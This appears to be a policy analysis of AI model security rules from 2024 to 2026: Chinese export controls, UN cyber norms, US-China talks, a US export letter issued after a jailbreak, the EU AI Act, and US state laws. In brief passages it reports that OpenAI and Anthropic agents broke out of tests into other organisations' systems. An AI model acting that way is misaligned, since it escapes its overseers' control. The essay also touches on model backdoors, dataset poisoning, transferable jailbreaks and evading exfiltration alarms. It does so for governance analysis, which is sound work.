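A developer that served both markets could use the same backups, access records and software audits for each. It would need separate content tests for China, because ETSI's standard has no test for politically forbidden answers. The Western texts give more guidance on model theft and agents. Neither side sets a level of protection for model weights comparable to RAND's scale, so a Chinese and an American developer could each follow their own government's advice and still be vulnerable to the other country's spies.

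### Draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to give foreign users access to one through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

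Under these rules, a foreign bank could still rent a closed Chinese model but might have to wait for a licence to run it on its own servers. Because the controls govern what owners may send abroad, they would protect a model from theft only if companies tightened their internal security to comply. They could also hinder cooperation. If the final list covers methods for protecting models or computing clusters, Chinese engineers may need permission to share those methods with foreign colleagues.

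### What the UN norms cover

China and the United States were among 20 governments whose experts agreed in 2015 on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. Under one norm, a state should not use cyber operations to damage another state's critical infrastructure or impair its operation. Under another, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain and prevent the spread of hidden harmful functions. Others encourage states to report vulnerabilities and share remedies.

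None of the norms mentions AI. A state that planted a backdoor in a popular open-weight model would fairly clearly breach the norm on hidden functions, because the model is a component in other people's products. It is less clear whether the norms protect developers and data centres, because each state decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. Britain classed data centres as critical in 2024, so on its reading the norm on critical infrastructure would cover an attack that shut one down. That norm might not cover an attack on a laboratory that trains models but serves no essential users.

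Theft is even harder to fit under the UN's rules, because copying a model's weights damages nothing and doesn't interrupt the developer's service. The closest rule comes from the G20, which includes China and the United States. In 2015 it agreed that no country should steal trade secrets by hacking in order to give its companies a competitive advantage. This fits the theft of a commercial model well, but it leaves room for espionage on grounds of national security. A government that steals a model with strong hacking abilities can say that it wanted the model for defence. In 2018, US officials accused China of breaking a similar promise that the two countries had made to each other.

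States now discuss the norms in a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, whose first full session took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records debates on threats, voluntary norms and a directory of national contact points. The forum has a working group on emerging threats and the effects of new technology. That group could state, without a new treaty, that the norm on supply chains applies to models and datasets.

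A separate UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, had taken place in Geneva two weeks earlier. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. That is nine times as many countries as endorsed the 2023 Guidelines. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was on the agenda, but the recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary were unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of safety mainly as protecting children from manipulation and abuse.

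This is understandable, since a government whose citizens have little access to AI has more urgent concerns than the theft of model weights from a company in California. The division of labour at the UN also leaves a gap, because the Global Dialogue deals only with civilian AI and the Global Mechanism deals with the conduct of states in cyberspace generally. The theft of a civilian model by an intelligence service is relevant to both, but neither has a text on it.

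### The US-Chinese talks of 2026

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart the talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first exchange took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Analysts at Fudan University thought the two governments used this channel because their trade teams already met often, but expected the dialogue to lean towards trade issues such as export controls.

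The United States used those talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, less than two weeks after three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Despite this accusation, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents during Xi's visit to Washington later that month. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. The science adviser Michael Kratsios said such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

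On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

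The incident channel is the only result that directly concerns the security of AI, and its use depends on the missing definition of an incident. The theft of a model by criminals might qualify, and so might an AI agent breaking out of a test and into foreign systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If each government decides case by case what to report, it will probably keep quiet about any incident that embarrasses one of its own companies.

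### Whether rivals can share defences

Supporters of cooperation argue that both governments lose if criminals obtain a powerful model, whichever country it came from. A gang with a stolen American model could attack Chinese hospitals, and Beijing would want an early warning. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials made the more self-interested case that talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If Washington wants talks for that reason, Chinese officials have good reason to share little.

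Sceptics reply that each side wants to break into the other's systems. Good advice to a rival makes that harder, so only general norms are possible. Both arguments can be right about different measures. A government gains from giving its rival a defence if

Δc · L > Δs · G.

Here Δc is the fall in the chance that criminals steal the rival's model, L is the government's own loss if they do, Δs is the fall in the chance that its spies succeed, and G is the value to the government of their success.

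Suppose, with invented figures, that L is 1 billion and G is 5 billion. Basic access controls cut the criminals' chance of success from 5% to 1%, but the spies' chance only from 30% to 29.5%. Sharing these controls saves the government 40 million (4% of L) and costs it 25 million (0.5% of G). Adding hardware that limits outgoing data cuts the criminals' chance from 1% to 0.5% and the spies' chance from 29.5% to 10%. Sharing the hardware saves the government 5 million (0.5% of L) and costs it 975 million (19.5% of G). On these figures, rivals would share protection against criminals, roughly up to RAND's SL3, and keep the rest to themselves. If G were above 8 billion, they would not share even the basic controls.

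Washington gains less from better security at Chinese companies than Beijing does from better security at American ones, because criminals have no need to steal a Chinese model that anyone can download. Most of the protective measures up to SL3 are also public already, and Chinese developers can read RAND's report and the joint guidance without an agreement. The talks would therefore have to offer something else, most obviously warnings.

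Some information helps defenders but is of little use to anyone else. One government could send the other the hash of a model file that contains malware, so that model-sharing sites can remove the file. It could also send the expired web addresses that an attacker has bought to poison an image dataset, or warn that thieves have taken a model and describe what the model can do. The hash of the stolen weights would help only a little, because changing a single weight changes the hash. The two countries could also agree on names for attacks and a form for reporting them, which would save time in an emergency.

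Defences that rely on a secret key are safer to share than those that rely on a secret method. An attacker who knows that a company encrypts its weights still needs the key, but someone trying to copy a model can avoid an alarm if they know which patterns trigger it. Working attacks are the most dangerous to share. Dziemian and colleagues found that a prompt that defeats one model often defeats others, so a prompt sent as a warning could be used to attack other models until their developers had strengthened their defences.

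Newly found software flaws raise the same problem, and Chinese law makes it worse. Since 2021, makers of software and network products have had to report flaws to the government within two days, and nobody may share information about an undisclosed flaw with a foreign organisation other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in an American AI library may therefore tell the company that makes it, but not CISA. American agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for use in their own operations. The two governments could more easily share information about a flaw after the maker has released a fix, and users who have not installed the fix would still need the warning.

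## 2025 and 2026: the United States between voluntary review and export orders

The United States has most of the frontier AI developers but no general federal law on protecting their models. In January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of AI chips and some model weights and was a forerunner of China's draft export list of October 2026. The Trump administration withdrew the rule and later asked developers to submit models for voluntary review. In June 2026 it also ordered one company to immediately stop serving foreigners.

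### A rule on model weights that nobody had to follow

Under the 2025 rule, companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most powerful models abroad, with exceptions for firms from close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models and set the threshold at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with one trillion weights would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The rule also offered data centre operators abroad a general permission to import AI chips if they met conditions on cyber, physical and staff security.

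Those conditions were the part most relevant to the security of AI, because export licences, like those in China's draft, do little against thieves.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The department said the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The administration promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that neither its form nor its timing was clear. The withdrawal also removed the planned entry for model weights on the government's list of controlled goods. When officials wanted to restrict a model a year later, they had no published rule to apply and wrote to a single company instead.

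### "Safety" becomes "security"

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

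The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar shift in American policy, away from concerns such as giving AI human values and towards protecting it from cyberattack. This is only part of the change, because "security" in these debates often means national security, and the main American test introduced in 2026 measures how well a model can attack other systems rather than how well its developer protects it.

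In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tested, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### From Mythos to the order of 2 June

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. RUSI recalls that OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, because it feared disinformation. This time, however, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing capacity to serve them and the government.

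In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test their models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. According to Just Security, Trump was due to sign an executive order on such testing that month but pulled it hours before the ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China.

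He signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are above a certain threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models".

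The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. Because the 30 days come before the partners' early access, the government may see a model two months before ordinary customers do if the partners then have it for a month.

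A separate part of the order gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse, with AI companies and infrastructure operators, for software vulnerabilities. Several companies' models may find the same flaw in software that hospitals use, for example. The clearinghouse should prevent duplicate searches, confirm the flaw is real, and coordinate how it is repaired and how the patch is distributed. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next budget.

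The administration presented these measures as cooperation with an industry it did not want to burden. The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The Congressional Research Service observed that this approach leaves gaps, because a developer may decline to take part and 30 days may be too short to find a danger. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems also gives spies another target. The order calls for "appropriate" cybersecurity and protection against insiders during a review, but does not set a measurable security level, such as those on RAND's scale.

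A presidential memorandum of 5 June deals more directly with protecting AI. It requires the NSA, the Defense and Energy Departments and the director of national intelligence to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI technology. This work could include joint testing and technical support, but companies' participation is voluntary.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department sent the company a letter on 12 June requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States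 and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. NIST classifies this as misuse. Officials feared that the technique would let anyone who learned it use the model's hacking abilities.

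Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in writing, and usually in confidence, that it needs a licence for particular exports. Export controls normally come as published rules that apply to every company with the listed goods or customers. The licence requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter, and the company must stop the exports until it has a licence. Commerce does not have to hold a hearing or wait for public comments, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the usual rulemaking procedures. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

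These letters can be issued quickly, but they apply unevenly, because a competitor with an equally capable model has no new duty unless it receives one too. The Commerce Department used such letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia and AMD from selling certain chips to China, and published a general rule some weeks later.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited as legal grounds the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military use a factual basis, but found no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person worldwide.

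The harder legal question is whether using Fable 5 counts as receiving an export. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. If a French engineer at Anthropic works directly with the weights, the company has probably released technology to her. But a Canadian who asks Fable 5 to check some code receives only an answer, not the weights.

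The Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely does not count as an export. It said so in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, and the cloud industry relied on them. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power.

Distillation gives Commerce a better argument, because a foreign company that collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train a model with similar abilities. But Harvard Law Review noted that under existing rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer does not count as an export to that person's country, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The argument therefore requires the possibility of copying to matter more for AI than for ordinary software. An Anthropic customer with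 staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon technique got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It also reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit.

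Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but the result still weakens the case for the order. A foreign intelligence service that wanted those flaws could have used a Chinese model. The order would have prevented more harm if the technique also unlocked abilities unique to Mythos, but Anthropic says it did not.

On 26 June a second letter allowed a group of trusted US organisations, including their foreign staff, to use Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fortune (2026) reported that he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. DW reported that a letter seen by Reuters listed promises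 by Anthropic, including one to look for and address security risks.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also rejects harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, rapid notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

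It also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale would have given officials and the company specific criteria to debate before the shutdown, though they could still have disagreed about the scores.

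### A framework that the public cannot read

The administration said it had completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August it presented the framework to companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. While a model is under review, companies would keep it in a high-security environment, log all access in detail and limit employees' access. These measures could protect the weights from insiders during the weeks of review, but Axios reported no requirements for the months before or after.

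The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to such models.

A review before release matters most for open-weight models, since the developer of a closed model can add safeguards or switch it off later, as Anthropic did. But a voluntary American review would hardly reach the strongest open-weight models, which come from China. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy said the framework was never the right tool for these models, and that restricting their use was a separate dispute. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought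 the exemption could help Chinese developers.

Some American makers of open-weight models feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Companies outside the briefings could not check what that approval required. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition from the left and right that wanted the framework published. The text was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

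Keeping the benchmark itself secret has a plausible purpose, since a published test could show attackers which abilities worry the government and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. These reasons do not apply to the rules on who may take part or how a company can challenge a decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. It proposed that independent research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners.

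In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre also issued voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents during AI tests, as Johnson reported.

### Is it licensing?

The order disclaims licensing, but critics say the government has since created a licensing system in practice. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The government cleared a broad release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that after the Anthropic order no developer could regard such a request as optional. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime".

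| | Review under Order 14409 | Letter of 12 June | Licensing by statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Nobody | Anthropic | Every developer the law covers |
| Criteria | Classified or unpublished | No detailed reasons in the letter | Normally set out in public |
| Timing | Before release | Three days after release | Usually before release |
| Penalty for refusing | None stated | Fines or prison | Whatever the law provides |

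The review has no penalty and the letter applied to one company for 18 days, so neither American measure is a licensing system on its own. Together they can work like one for a large developer with foreign customers, because a company that declines a request knows how quickly the government can cut off those customers. It is hard to tell how much fear of this influenced OpenAI's decision to limit its launch. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step towards wider release, and the company also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Washington.

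However, a large developer could stay outside the voluntary review for at least some time. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that the White House was still publicly urging Meta to submit models in late June. An essay in Just Security also argued that courts would quickly block compulsory permits that had no basis in statute. But a legal challenge takes time, and a company can lose customers while it waits. The decisive test would be a developer releasing a covered model against the government's wishes.

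Critics also disagree about the remedy. Another essay in Just Security called the benchmark a sound basis for reviewing models but faulted the review for not being binding. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected mainly to making the decision after release and without agreed thresholds. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals.

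Anthropic's position was closer to that of the critics who want binding rules. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and applied equally to all frontier developers. Such rules may be less of a burden for large companies than for small ones, but with published criteria, Anthropic would have known before 9 June what its safeguards had to withstand.

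### Allies without access

The letter's licence requirement applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence officer, because both are foreign. It made no exception for allied countries, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners, who wanted to use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

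This was hard to reconcile with the joint guidance. On 22 June, during the shutdown, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies urged organisations to use AI in their defences. At the time, Anthropic's customers in all five countries, including the United States, had no access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. They could still use other models, including Anthropic's older ones, but those outside the United States could not rely on having access to the best tool during a dispute in Washington.

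The August framework left it unclear whether allied governments could become trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If they cannot, American officials may learn about a model's hacking abilities weeks before the allied agencies they write joint advice with.

RUSI expects such episodes to strengthen efforts to build models outside the United States. The European Commission had just announced a package on technological sovereignty, and British companies including BAE Systems were planning a national frontier model. These projects also had other motives. A European developer may still depend on American chips. Other countries may choose open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme did when it adopted Alibaba's Qwen.

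The 2023 Guidelines advise keeping a replacement ready for essential components. This advice was meant for cases where a supplier has poor security, but a replacement would also help a bank in Frankfurt, for example, if a government cut off its supplier. An export letter cannot switch off an open-weight model that the bank keeps on its own servers, but the bank itself then has to protect the model and check it for tampering.

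## 2024 to 2026: security duties with legal force

The European Union, California and New York already had security rules in law when Anthropic called in June 2026 for legal rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Illinois followed in July. The EU's AI Act requires developers to reach a level of security that it describes only as "adequate" or "appropriate". The US state laws require large developers to publish a security plan and follow it, but let each developer decide how strong the plan is.

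| Law | Who has the duty | Main security duty | Start | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
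| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products | Secure design, updates, reports of attacks | Reports from 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a plan | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a plan | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
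| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a plan, with a yearly audit | Reports from 2027, plan and audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

For large companies, the higher of the two EU amounts applies. South Korea and Japan also have AI laws, but neither contains a specific duty to protect a model from theft.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, lists several attacks that researchers first demonstrated in laboratories. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components such as a downloaded model, evasion attacks and attacks on confidentiality. These measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but the Act sets no specific threshold for meeting this requirement.

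For example, a company that sells credit-scoring software would have to consider whether applicants could turn a refusal into an approval with small changes to a form, and whether outsiders could plant false records in the training data. It would document its tests and defences and declare that the software complies. For this kind of system, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no independent body has to confirm before the sale that the defences work. An authority may ask for the documents later.

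None of this is in force yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The Act also exempts most systems already on the market at the start date unless their design changes significantly. A lender could therefore buy credit-scoring software in November 2027 and use it for years without it ever having to meet Article 15. The lender must still secure its computer systems under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, which has applied since January 2025.

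### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 already applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The threshold in the US state laws is ten times as high. A model with one trillion weights crosses the EU threshold after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The provider must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

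Independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how a provider can meet these duties. Its security chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires each signatory to define a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Protection against insiders and criminals corresponds roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale. The code does not explicitly require every company to plan for foreign intelligence services, but the developer of a leading model would find it hard to justify leaving them out.

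The code then lists measures for reaching the goal. For unreleased weights, a signatory keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypts the files and uses confidential computing when the model runs. It limits what can leave through the software that has access to the weights and, at least every six months, reviews who may use that software. It also screens staff and has outsiders test its defences. A signatory can replace a listed measure if it explains how the replacement achieves the same aim. The code exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing them.

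A signatory describes its goal and measures in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing these rules, by the time the model goes on sale. The report must explain how far the measures match international standards or other guidance, and the code gives RAND's study of model weights as an example. This gives RAND's levels a small role in law, because the AI Office can ask why a developer that expects attacks by spies has defences suited to stopping criminals, although the code does not require SL4. The public may see only a summary of the report.

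Signing the code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Commission assesses signatories mainly by checking whether they follow the code, and can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under Article 55 but must show compliance another way. The Future of Life Institute points out in its guide that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that adopted every listed measure could still lose a case if the Commission found its protection inadequate.

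### The first inquiries by the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines. It had used the first of these powers by 26 August, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training.

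The AI Office then looked more closely at OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had voluntarily given the office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. The office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

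The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption may cover both incidents. According to Stanciuc, unnamed people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breakouts could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whether the exemption applies also matters for the theft of unreleased models, since they are not yet on the market. The Commission may also have difficulty with timing, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

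The AI Office has few people for this work. In an answer about Anthropic's Mythos model, the Commission said that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the office technical support, but a few dozen officials cannot inspect the data centres of 30 companies in any depth, so they will depend heavily on the companies' written accounts.

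### AI products under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law of 2024, covers products with digital elements, such as cameras, phone apps and programs that customers install. It is not specifically about AI, but it applies to an AI coding assistant that a customer installs. If the assistant depends on a model on the maker's servers, the law can cover that model too. It generally excludes services that customers use only through a website.

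From December 2027, the maker must assess the product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates for its expected lifetime, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, has had to send a warning within 24 hours and fuller details within 72 hours. The warning goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA.

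If a product that is also a high-risk AI system meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and its declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection in Article 15 of the AI Act, the law treats it as complying with that article's cybersecurity rules. The maker then does not have to prove the same access controls twice. The declaration must also cover poisoning and evasion attacks, but neither act has a test for resistance to them.

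### Three US states with one template

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law does not specify how strong those practices must be.

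The framework has legal force because the company must also follow it. Suppose one developer writes that two people approve every copy of the weights, and another writes that it uses "industry-standard controls". If an employee at each company copies the weights alone, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the first company for breaking its own rule. The attorney general would have to prove what "industry-standard controls" meant to penalize the second. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They may also black out details that would help attackers, which is sensible but makes the published frameworks harder to compare.

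SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report problems. For this purpose, these incidents include a theft of model weights that causes damage to or loss of property. A security engineer who sees the company ignoring its own framework can therefore tell the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it. Such reports could reveal failures to follow the framework that outsiders would not notice.

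The bill that New York's legislature first passed was stronger than the final law. It required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The final version follows California's law. Its clause on weights, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is the same except that the developer must describe its practices "in detail". The amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York did create an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and add reporting requirements.

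The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside check by requiring a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted framework, examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This is the strongest check in the three laws, but the auditor doesn't test whether the framework would prevent theft.

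The Illinois Act requires developers to publish a framework describing their safeguards from 1 January 2028. Nee overstates this duty in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, writing that Illinois requires developers to adopt safeguards for weights from 1 January 2027.

### Defence contracts and bills in Congress

Buyers can set security requirements in their contracts even where legislatures have set none. US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information must already meet 110 security requirements written by NIST and report cyber incidents to the Defense Department within 72 hours. The department began phasing in certification in November 2025, and many contractors will need an outside assessor. A contractor that lies about its security could face a fraud claim for three times the government's loss.

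These rules protect the government's information, so they cover a model's weights only if the weights contain such information or are stored on the same systems. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, Congress told the department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in its contract rules. The framework must address insider threats, data poisoning, tampering and theft, with the strictest protection for the most capable systems. The requirements bind a supplier only once they appear in its contract. They could then set a more exact standard than any of the state laws, though a developer that finds them too expensive can decline to sell to the department.

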